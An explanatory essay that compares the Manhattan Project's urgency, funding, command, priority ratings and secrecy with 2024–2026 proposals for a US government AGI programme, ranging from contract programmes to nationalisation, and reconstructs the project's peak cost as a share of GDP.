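# Calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI and the Scale of Private AI Spending

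## The Manhattan Project and what AI proposals borrow from it

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. It ran from 1942 to 1946 and cost about $2.2 billion, or some $22 billion in 2008 prices, according to an estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Since the end of the Cold War, its name has become a stock phrase for any large public effort to reach a technical goal. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, an essay by the historian Alex Wellerstein for the Federation of American Scientists, lists calls for a new Manhattan Project for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements.

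In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The request appeared in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. By then a handful of private companies were already spending more on data centres and chips, relative to US GDP, than the Manhattan Project had in its most expensive year, when it took 0.4 percent of GDP. The case for a government programme therefore has to rest on what the Manhattan Project had in 1942 besides money.

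AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and the commission's contains two different standards. The commission describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could equal most people at everything and still fall well short of the second standard.

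A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Above all, it needs compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process a very large amount of text, images or other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, uses at most 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The actual total is lower because chips are idle part of the time while data reaches them. Capital spending, or capex, is the money a company puts into long-lived assets, which for AI are mostly data centres, chips and power equipment. It excludes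 salaries and electricity bills.

### How the bomb project worked

The project began with a discovery in Berlin just before Christmas 1938, when two German chemists found that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it. Physicists soon saw that the process might sustain itself and release enormous energy. *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history (Gosling 2010), recounts that physicists who had fled fascism in Europe feared Hitler would get a bomb first. They helped Albert Einstein draft a letter of warning, which reached President Roosevelt in October 1939. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which made its first outlay, $6,000, in February 1940.

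Work moved slowly until the summer of 1941, when a British committee reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and that one could be ready in roughly two years. Roosevelt approved the project in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor. The fear that Germany would build a bomb first turned out to be mistaken. German scientists studied fission, but at the end of the war they were little nearer to a weapon than at the start.

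The hard part of building the bomb was producing the fuel. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and chemical methods cannot separate it from the common form, uranium-238, because the two react identically. Engineers had to use the slight difference in their weight. One method sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which deflects lighter atoms more. Another pushed uranium gas through a porous barrier, which lighter molecules pass through more readily, and a third spun the gas in a centrifuge. Engineers could also avoid separation by using a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element that chemists could extract.

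In May 1942 the scientists in charge could not tell which of these four methods would work best, so they recommended pushing all of them towards production at once. In November the project dropped the centrifuge and moved the other three to full-scale construction without pilot plants. On 1 December General Groves, who by then ran the project, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium production facilities. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

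Skipping the pilot stage caused problems. When the magnetic separation plant started up in late 1943, its vacuum tanks leaked and its magnet coils shorted out, and Groves had to close the first production line and send the coils back to the manufacturer. The gas plant still had no usable barrier. In 1944 Groves took up another method, which the Navy had been developing on its own, and began to link the plants so that slightly enriched uranium from one could feed the next. This approach was inefficient, but it saved time and protected the project against the failure of any single method.

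The Manhattan Project had three main sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, held the uranium plants on 59,000 acres from which about 3,000 residents had to move within weeks. Planners expected a town of 13,000 people, but it had 75,000 by September 1945. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium beside the Columbia River, where there was cold water, hydroelectric power and very few people nearby. At Los Alamos, in New Mexico, J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory designed the weapon. Wellerstein attributes around 80 percent of the total expense to Hanford and Oak Ridge and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, the best-known site. By cost, the project was mainly an industrial building programme, and a company would now book much of the money as capital spending.

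Private firms did most of that building. The engineering company Stone & Webster designed and built the magnetic separation plant, and Tennessee Eastman, a chemical manufacturer, ran it. DuPont took on plutonium production, which required scaling up the chemical extraction about a billionfold from the laboratory. The Chicago physicists complained that their laboratory was turning into a subsidiary of DuPont. The company, which critics had accused of profiteering in the First World War, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs, offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business when the war ended. A frontier AI lab earns its money by selling the models it trains, so accepting DuPont's terms would mean giving up its business.

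### Five features that can come apart

Proposals for an AGI project draw on five features of this history: urgency, money, single command, priority over suppliers, and secrecy.

**Urgency** in the bomb project meant that speed mattered more than money or good order. On 5 October 1942 Groves gave the Chicago scientists a week to settle on a reactor design and told them that even a wrong decision was better than none. In the AI proposals, China replaces Germany as the rival. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes a commission's finding that the two countries are "neck and neck". Its headline credits Congress with what was only the commission's advice. The finding covers a range of emerging technologies, with different leaders in different ones, so it is weak evidence of a close race for AGI in particular. The wartime case also gives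 reason for caution about such judgements, because the programme continued after its original reason had gone. Wellerstein points out that the bomb began as a deterrent to a German one and became, with little debate, a weapon for use on Japan.

The government supplied as much **money** as the work turned out to need. An early estimate put the cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime science for Roosevelt, later guessed that the whole effort would cost $400 million. The final bill was more than five times Bush's figure. An AI programme that copied this feature would need a commitment to fund the work for several years, even if early estimates proved too low, rather than a large grant in one year.

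The Manhattan Project came under a **single command** on 17 September 1942, when Colonel Leslie Groves took charge. Until then a scientific committee and the Army had run parallel parts of the work, with no way to settle disputes between them, and the Army's first district engineer had put off buying the Tennessee site pending further study. Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon and became a general within the week, moved to acquire the land within two days. He answered to a small committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's science office. His job included choosing between university laboratories that were competing to have their own separation method adopted. The head of an AGI project would instead face competing companies with shareholders and paying customers, an obstacle Groves did not have.

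**Priority over suppliers** gave the project first claim on scarce materials. In wartime, the War Production Board and the military rated orders by urgency, and manufacturers had to fill them in that sequence. According to the internal history of the project's priorities programme (Manhattan District, 1947), the project as a whole carried an ordinary rating, level with other war construction, "in order not to attract undue attention". But from 26 September 1942, its officers could give a AAA rating, which overrode the ordinary ratings, to any individual order that would otherwise arrive late. The project's basic rating rose in steps and reached AA-1 in July 1944.

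Having first claim on a material does not increase its supply, though. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets at Oak Ridge. Similarly, a priority rating could move a government order for AI chips to the front of the queue, delaying other customers' orders, but it would not make a chip factory produce more.

**Secrecy** shaped every other part of the project, especially its relations with Congress. The project first drew on money that Congress had approved for other purposes. In 1944 the administration asked for more, and Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Seven or eight lawmakers knew about the bomb, according to Catie Edmondson, the *New York Times* reporter who traced the appropriation, in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One of them, Senator Elmer Thomas, described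 in a memoir his astonishment at hearing about it. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on Groves and other authorities, therefore goes too far in reporting that the congressional leaders who agreed to the funding "remained completely in the dark", though the phrase does fit the hundreds of other members who voted for the bill.

Some of those members grew restless. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) records that he told a House subcommittee the project had spent $1.2 billion, then declined to answer several further questions. By then the project employed 120,000 people, and rumours of waste were going round the Capitol. When Representative Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation, Patterson told him and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending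 on land, housing and roads, believing this would satisfy him for the time being.

Secrecy helped Groves a great deal. Gosling calls it "a blessing in disguise" because it let the project make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. It also hid the overruns, but it worked less well against spies. Soviet intelligence penetrated the project deeply, and for several years secrecy left Congress less well informed than Stalin. The project's own historians wrote in 1944 that prompt action had stopped any substantial leak, but Aftergood (2014) notes in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that they were wrong.

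The Manhattan Project itself acquired these features at different times. The refugee physicists felt the urgency in 1939, when the government had spent nothing. Bush blocked further publication on uranium after he took charge of the research in 1940, well before the Army was involved. The project got unified command, the AAA authority and its first really large sums in the last four months of 1942. A proposal for AGI can likewise adopt some of these features without the others. The commission's recommendation adopts urgency, money and priority. It uses the word "racing" and calls for multiyear contracts with AI and data-centre companies and for the highest defence priority rating. It does not name a commander or call for the work to be classified. Another plan could do nearly the opposite by putting the frontier labs under one director and requiring security clearances, while private investors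 kept paying for the chips.

An AI proposal that leaves out one feature of the Manhattan Project can weaken the features it keeps. Wellerstein observes that nobody could have called publicly for the original project, since its security officers would have silenced them. A programme that begins with a published recommendation to Congress lacks that secrecy, so its managers would have to explain each overrun to the committees that fund it. Groves did not have to do this for most of the war.

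## What the proposals ask the government to do

Plans put forward since 2024 differ most in how much control the government would take over AI companies. In a contract programme, the government pays companies to do the work but leaves them in private hands, whereas in a state-run project it owns the laboratory or commands it directly. The commission invoked the Manhattan Project but described a contract programme. Plans closer to state ownership come from other people and often have different aims.

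### A contract programme without a budget

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations and ranked ten as most important, with the AGI proposal listed first. The commissioners voted unanimously for the whole report, which also covers export controls, Taiwan and unsafe consumer goods, so the vote does not show how strongly each of them felt about AGI. In a short recommendation, the commission defines AGI and asks Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with corresponding funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asks Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating, the highest US defence priority rating, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

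The commission named no sum or deadline for the programme and no agency to run it. It was much more specific about other matters, such as export controls, where it wanted the Commerce Department to inform Congress within 30 days of each licence to sell to a blacklisted company and listed the departments that should sit on a new task force. It did not propose a government laboratory, and it mentioned only companies as doing the work.

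Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, confirmed this reading in an interview with Axios in February 2025. He said the programme "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, he added, had also worked through contracts with industry. He is right that contractors did the work, but the wartime contractors built the bomb for a single customer, while an AI company would want to keep selling its models to others.

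The commission did not say who would own an AGI that a company trained with public money, or whether the company could offer it to other customers. Its recommendation is compatible with a contract under which the government buys the finished model outright, licenses it, or pays only for data centres and lets the company keep whatever it trains there. The last option would subsidise a supplier without giving the government an AGI of its own.

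The request for multiyear authority arises because Congress normally provides money one year at a time, and US law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not yet provided. A company that builds a data centre for the government needs several years of payments to recover its costs, so a one-year contract leaves the company with most of the risk.

Under a multiyear contract, an agency agrees at the start to buy a set amount over several years, usually up to five. Congress still votes on the money each year. If it stops funding the contract, the agency cancels the remaining years and pays the company a cancellation charge, up to a ceiling in the contract, for investment the company has not yet recovered. Suppose a company spends $10 billion building a data centre, and the government agrees to pay it $3 billion a year for five years, of which $2 billion covers construction and $1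 billion covers running costs. If Congress stopped the funding after two years, the company would have recovered $4 billion of its construction costs, and a full cancellation charge would be $6 billion.

The company can show that promise to its lenders, which makes the data centre easier to finance, but Congress loses some of its freedom to change course because cancelling costs money. Congress ordinarily has to approve large military contracts of this kind one by one. The commission asked for "broad" authority, which probably meant that officials should be able to sign many of them without returning to Congress each time.

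Four months before the commission reported, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) described an even looser plan. It reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, were drafting an executive order to start a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. The draft also called for an immediate review of "burdensome" regulations and for "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

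Staff at the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit run by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft. The institute said the draft was not an official position, and the Trump campaign pointed to an earlier statement that only Trump or his campaign could announce policy. The draft's plan had little in common with the original Manhattan Project except its military purpose. It called for several projects instead of one and gave industry a leading role in checking its own products. The Post expected companies that already sold to the Pentagon, such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale, to benefit.

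### What a DX rating would do to a private chip order

A DX rating would help the commission's programme more than money alone, because it would change the order in which companies serve their customers. The Commerce Department runs the rating system under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The federal purchasing rules in *Priorities and Allocations* describe two levels, DO and DX. A supplier must put DO orders ahead of unrated ones, and DX orders ahead of both. All DX orders rank equally.

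The process starts when an authorised buyer sends a supplier an order that contains the rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the priority rules. The supplier then has ten working days to accept or reject a DX order in writing, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019). It must usually accept. It cannot refuse on the ground that it has already promised the goods to an ordinary customer, and it cannot charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. If it cannot meet the delivery date even after setting aside lower-priority orders, it must offer the earliest date it can.

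Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preferential scheduling*, a supplier that accepts a rated order has to rearrange its production only if it would otherwise miss the rated delivery date. If a rated order conflicts with an unrated one, the unrated order has to wait, even if the supplier must divert goods that are finished and ready to ship.

A chip company might, for example, have promised 20,000 AI chips to a private cloud provider for 1 September and expect to have exactly that many. In early July the Pentagon places a DX-rated order for 15,000 of the same chips, also for 1 September. If the company can obtain another 15,000 in time, both customers receive what they ordered and the rating makes no difference. If it cannot, the Pentagon receives 15,000 chips at the normal price, and the cloud provider receives 5,000 and waits for the rest. The cloud provider's earlier contract does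 not give it priority, and it could not recover damages because the Defense Production Act shields suppliers from liability for delays caused by following the rules.

The chip company would also place rated orders with its own suppliers for memory and other parts, and those suppliers would have to rearrange their production in the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) specifies that each of these orders must contain all four elements of the original. Passing the rating down makes the system powerful for a complicated product, because a shortage of one part can hold up the whole delivery.

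The cloud provider would fare better if it joined the national project. A buyer with the authority to do so can turn an existing unrated order into a rated one, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes or cancellations of priority ratings and rated orders* requires the supplier to give that order preference from the day it receives the change. The commission wanted to hire the leading AI and cloud companies, which are also the largest buyers of AI chips. If most of their orders carried a DX rating, the supplier would rank those orders equally and fill them by delivery date, then by date of receipt. The queue among these companies would therefore change little. The delays would fall on buyers outside the programme, such as universities and smaller AI companies, and on military programmes with only a DO rating.

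A DX rating for the whole "artificial intelligence ecosystem" is therefore weaker than it sounds. Groves's officers kept the wartime AAA rating scarce by giving it only to individual orders. To help a project gain on its domestic rivals, the government would likewise have to reserve the DX rating for a few orders or for one developer, though the commission did not propose choosing a developer.

The rules also let a company refuse a rated order for a chip that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the number, or the share of production, that it sold.

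Geography is a bigger obstacle, since US priority rules do not bind factories in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added nine countries, including Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan, to its list of allies that have supply arrangements with the Pentagon. The government could make an American chip designer hand over chips that had already arrived from Taiwan, but it could not order TSMC to make more of them sooner.

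### The evidence for a race

The commission justified these proposals by pointing to competition with China. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics replied that the commission's own report offers almost no evidence for this. The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. It also contains basic errors, including several references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The errors suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text, but the missing evidence matters more, because the commission could get product names wrong and still be right about China.

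China's published plans do not settle whether it was racing to build AGI. In 2017 its government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The plan described this goal in terms of research, applications and a domestic AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, and it also called for AI laws and ethical standards. These are ordinary aims of industrial policy, and the plan did not mention building a machine that could match people at everything. But a public document from 2017 is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately intended in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed many governments' views of the technology. On this evidence, China wanted to lead in AI, but the commission had not shown that it was racing to build AGI.

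In the February 2025 interview, Kuiken argued that the United States should act without waiting for the missing evidence. He recalled telling his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on intelligence agencies for a warning. His point seemed timely because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that came closer to the American ones than many in Washington had expected. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said he worried about complacency while China surged ahead.

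DeepSeek's success was good evidence that Chinese engineers were capable, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese state had decided to race for AGI. Kuiken's concern about surprise supports watching Chinese laboratories more closely, whatever Beijing intends. It gives less support to a public American race, which is riskier because it could persuade Chinese leaders to begin the race that the commission feared.

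Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks "along the way", but mainly answered that most people would rather see the US government have this capability than the Chinese government. That addresses which country should have AGI but not whether anyone could control it. His answer also fits poorly with a contract programme, in which the companies might own the AGI and the government might be only a large customer.

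### Aschenbrenner's merged laboratory

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a project under much more government control in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by about 2027 or 2028 the government would be taking charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. He called this effort "The Project." He presented it mainly as a forecast, though he also argued that no other arrangement would be sane.

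Aschenbrenner compared the government's likely relationship with the AI companies to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He allowed that the government might buy the companies or put their researchers on the military payroll, but he did not expect it to. The AI labs, the large cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture through defence contracts or something similar. The labs would agree to merge "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", much as they had agreed to safety commitments at the White House in 2023, though his quotation marks around "voluntarily" suggest that he expected pressure. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

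US law already has a way to get competitors to cooperate in this way. In June 2026 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act because of munitions shortages during the war with Iran. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that he relied on a section that lets private firms make "voluntary agreements" with the government for national defence. Firms that follow such an agreement gain some protection from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from coordinating. An agreement could let AI labs share security measures or pool chips. It would fall well short of the merger Aschenbrenner had in mind, since each firm would keep its own management.

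Of his reasons for a government project, Aschenbrenner stressed espionage most. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. He argued that a private company probably could not protect its weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and that security alone was almost enough to make a government project necessary. The researchers would therefore accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs.

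Others have made the same argument since. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all US frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) relies on a more cautious finding by the research organisation RAND, that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help.

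The government could, however, help a company while leaving it independent. Intelligence agencies could vet its staff, share warnings with it and advise on the security of its buildings, as they do for defence contractors. RAND's finding is a good reason for that kind of help, but a merger needs a further argument.

Aschenbrenner's case for merging the labs rests partly on safety. He expected a period in which AI systems would improve very quickly and researchers would see ambiguous signs that a new model might be unsafe. They might want to delay the next training run by a few months, but a lab with close competitors would be afraid to wait. A merger would remove the domestic competitors, and a single project well ahead of China could "spend some of our lead" on solving the problem. The argument depends on the project having a lead, and on its managers being willing to give some of it up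 when their mission is to beat China. Aschenbrenner admitted that he was not confident a government would handle this well, but he thought startups would handle it worse.

Aschenbrenner also argued that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that the head of a private company should no more command it than the nuclear arsenal. He wrote that courts, elections and military traditions have long restrained the government's use of force, while the special governance structures of AI labs had failed their first test. A secret project can escape some of those restraints, as the Manhattan Project escaped most scrutiny by Congress. Aschenbrenner recognized this problem. He wanted Congress to know about the project and suggested that the Senate confirm its senior officials. He also noted that very few people had worked out a sound chain of command, and he did not offer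 a detailed one himself.

He thought the companies would regain much of their freedom later. Boeing had used what it learned from building military bombers to build the 707 passenger jet, and he expected AI companies to pursue civilian products in a similar way once the dangerous period had passed. He also imagined a close alliance of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States had pooled their nuclear work. Other countries would receive a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up building their own superintelligence.

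*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes the plan's comparison of AGI to the atomic bomb. A bomb is a single finished weapon, and a government that wants to keep it secret has to control the industry that makes it. AGI might instead be an input that thousands of businesses use in different products, much as they use electricity or software. The government could then keep its own military uses secret without controlling everyone who supplies or uses the technology, as it does with most military technologies. Aschenbrenner's comparison is reasonable if one laboratory suddenly gains a model far beyond all others, but the government would have little left to keep secret if several companies sell similar models to the public.

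### Public shares, vetoes and seizure

During 2026 a different group began to call for government ownership, and most of them did not want to build AGI faster. Discussion of nationalisation increased in March, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warning that companies would provoke nationalisation if they threatened white-collar jobs and also refused to work with the military. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think it very likely as things stood.

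At the start of June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each of the largest AI companies. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile article in a libertarian magazine, describes the terms. The companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares, which a government fund would hold. The government would get voting rights, board seats and the power to block decisions it judged harmful to citizens. Sanders argued that AI companies had built their products from books, art, journalism and computer code that generations of people had created, so the public had a claim on the results.

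The plan would halve the existing owners' share of each company without compensating them. It would not add chips or hire researchers. Its main instrument is a veto, which is much more useful for stopping or slowing a company than for winning a race. In that respect, it is nearly the opposite of the commission's proposal, although both would increase the government's role.

President Trump also showed interest in public stakes, on easier terms. He said on 5 June that the government might take shares in AI companies, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Dolan's Reuters column *Automatic for the people* reports that officials had already held early talks with AI companies, including with Altman, about giving up shares voluntarily. The returns could go to public purposes or to American households.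 Trump described the idea as close to a "partnership with the American public".

Trump had in mind the government's recent investment in Intel. In August 2025, his administration turned grants to the chip company into a stake of about 10 percent, which Dolan writes had since grown in value from $10 billion to $50 billion. That gain makes government stakes attractive as an investment, but it does not show that the government can direct a technology company well.

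OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. That stake would bring in money but would not let officials decide what the company builds. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, writes that sharing profits could also help the companies by making the public more willing to accept them. He suggests that governments could take small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public computing power, defence contracts or energy support.

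Kalash also argues that nationalisation usually starts with measures like these, along with export controls and security vetoes, and that in this sense the nationalisation of AI has already begun. This is a very broad use of the word. If a defence contract or an export rule counts as nationalisation, then the United States nationalised its aircraft industry decades ago, and the term no longer distinguishes companies that sell to the government from companies the government controls.

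In the autumn, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full state ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that it should not stay in the hands of a few very rich owners. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid large sums to the owners of companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He corrected them three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, writing that the owners should receive nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

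The act's priority rules would not achieve this. They let the government have its orders filled before those of other customers, but a supplier may refuse a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's normal payment terms. The rules do not transfer ownership of the supplier. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. A seizure without payment would therefore need a new legal basis and would almost certainly reach the Supreme Court.

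Opponents object to all of these proposals. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major revolution in communications technology has produced calls for political control or ownership, in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. This history is a reason to be sceptical of such calls, but it does not show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies. Reason responds more directly to Sanders's argument, saying that influencing a product does not give anyone a share in it. On that view, a novelist whose books helped to train a model may have a copyright claim, but the government has no claim on the company.

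### From contracts to ownership

The 2024 draft order would have the government work mainly through contracts. The commission's programme would give the government slightly more control, because a DX rating lets it put its orders ahead of a supplier's other commitments. A small public stake would change who owns the companies but hardly affect how they work. Sanders's plan goes much further, since half the shares and a veto would let officials block a company's decisions, though not run the company.

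Under the Project, private investors might keep most of their shares, so the government could own less than it would under Sanders's plan. But the government would direct the research, choose who could work on it and decide when to slow down, which makes the Project state-run in practice. Only Ackerman's proposal would make the government sole owner.

Proposals with similar motives can differ in how much control they would give the government. The commission proposes contracts and Aschenbrenner proposes a merger, both in order to beat China. People who want public control of AI have proposed measures ranging from a share of the profits to confiscation. The table orders the plans by how much control the government would gain. Where a plan leaves a point unsettled, the entry gives the most likely consequence or marks the point as open.

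| Plan | Who pays | Who commands | What is secret | What happens to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order by Trump allies (2024) | Government, through military spending | The military for its own projects; industry-led agencies for testing AI models | Probably the military technology | They stay private and face fewer rules |
| Small public stake (2026) | Companies, by giving up shares | Existing managers | No change | They stay private, with the government as a minor shareholder |
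| Commission's programme (2024) | Congress; no sum given | Open; companies do the work under contract | Open | They stay private and gain a large customer with first claim on supplies |
| Sanders's plan (2026) | Existing shareholders, through a tax paid in shares | Existing managers, subject to a government veto | Company secrets, which government board members could see | The public owns half |
| Aschenbrenner's The Project (2024) | Congress, with trillions of dollars | Government, through a joint venture | The research, the model weights and the work at the secure site | The labs merge, then return to civilian products later |
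| Ackerman's nationalisation (2026) | Existing owners, who receive nothing | Government | Company secrets pass to the state | The state takes them over |

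## Where the 0.4 percent of GDP comes from

The commission put no price on its programme, so estimates of the size of an AI Manhattan Project usually start from the original project's peak annual cost, 0.4 percent of GDP. Deborah Stine, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, produced that figure for a debate about energy. In 2009 some members of Congress proposed a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence", which the House voted down in June by 256 votes to 172. Stine compared federal spending on energy research with spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

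By her count, the bomb project also took 1 percent of all federal spending in its peak year. Energy research never took more than 0.1 percent of GDP, but it had the highest total cost of the three, at $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars. Apollo cost $98 billion and the bomb $22 billion. A programme that spends about $3 billion a year for decades is not a crash programme, however large the total. The peak-year share is useful because it measures how intense an effort was.

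### The peak came in 1944

A note in the Congressional Research Service report gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, which is almost certainly a mistake. Stine took the yearly spending from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which cites the same history, gives 1944 as the year of highest spending. Gosling writes that spending had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944. Statista's *Monthly expenditure of the Manhattan Project from August 1942 to December 1946* (2023), which credits the Department of Energy for its data, also shows spending peaking in mid-1944 and declining over 1945.

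The totals also rule out 1946. Brookings counts $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, and Statista counts $2.19 billion up to the end of 1946, which leaves about $0.3 billion for 1946, or 0.13 percent of that year's GDP. Stine may have meant the government's 1946 fiscal year, which ran from July 1945 to June 1946 and so began before the war ended. But spending was already falling by then, and the previous fiscal year must have cost more.

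Stine's percentages also fit a wartime year better than 1946. If the same sum was 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal outlays, outlays were about 40 percent of GDP. Federal spending was a little over 40 percent of GDP in fiscal 1944 and 1945, but only about a quarter in fiscal 1946, when a project that took 0.4 percent of GDP would have taken about 1.6 percent of outlays. She probably calculated the shares from a wartime year and gave the wrong date.

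The 0.4 percent figure is consistent with spending in 1944. *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost*, an article on the personal finance site Moneyzine, puts GDP that year at $224.4 billion, in line with the official national accounts. At that level, 0.4 percent is about $900 million, or $75 million a month. Spending $100 million in every month of 1944 would have brought the share to 0.53 percent, which is too high because spending only reached that rate around the middle of the year. Spreading the project's $1.89 billion evenly from August 1942 to December 1945 would give about 0.25 percent of 1944 GDP per year, which is too low because the busiest year must have been above the average. The 0.4 percent lies about halfway between these limits. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, but that would hardly affect a comparison with AI companies that spend several times as much.

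Spending peaked when it did because most of the money went into building. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reproduces a breakdown from Hewlett and Anderson in which 73 percent of the spending to the end of 1945 went to "plant" and the rest to "operations". Hewlett and Anderson did not define these categories, but Wellerstein's best guess is that plant means construction and large one-off purchases, while operations means everyday costs such as wages and electricity. Plant made up 89 percent of spending at the gas separation facility in Oak Ridge and 87 percent at Hanford, but only 63 percent at the magnetic separation facility, because it cost more to run.

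This breakdown matters for the comparison with AI because the 0.4 percent includes running costs, while a company's capital spending does not. If plant took the same 73 percent of spending in 1944 as over the whole period, the project's capital spending peaked at about 0.3 percent of GDP. That figure is rough, and the plant category probably covered more than buildings and machines, since it includes 91 percent of the money for research and development. Still, comparing a company's capital spending with the full 0.4 percent slightly overstates the Manhattan Project's relative size.

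### Three ways to restate the cost today

The Manhattan Project cost $30 billion, $122 billion or $300 billion in today's money, depending on the method. The last two figures in the table are based on a US GDP of about $30.5 trillion, which is implied by a calculation in Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
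|---|---|---|---|
| Price inflation | $2.2 billion, multiplied by the rise in prices | $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or somewhat over $30 billion today, for the whole project | What would the same goods and labour cost now? |
| Peak-year share | 0.4 percent of today's GDP | About $122 billion in a single year | How much of its output did the country give up at the height of the effort? |
| Total cost over one year's GDP | $2.19 billion is 0.98 percent of 1944's GDP; the same share of today's GDP | About $300 billion for the whole project | How large was the whole bill for an economy of that size? |

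The result of the first method depends partly on the choice of price index. Stine used the index for GDP, which tracks the average price of everything the country produces. Brookings converted a smaller sum, $1.89 billion, into $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. That is almost the same as Stine's result in 2008 dollars, even though prices rose between those years, so the two must have used different indexes. Wellerstein converted the $1.89 billion into $30 billion in 2012 dollars. He used an index of labour costs because most of the work was construction. That gives a higher figure because wages have risen faster than prices as workers have become more productive.

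That figure is useful for judging whether a government could afford to build the same plants again, but it understates how much of its economy the country committed in 1944, because the economy has grown much faster than prices. US GDP in dollars is now about 136 times what it was in 1944. Prices rose by a factor of roughly 15, and real output grew about ninefold. The same inflation-adjusted cost would therefore take up only about a ninth as large a share of GDP today.

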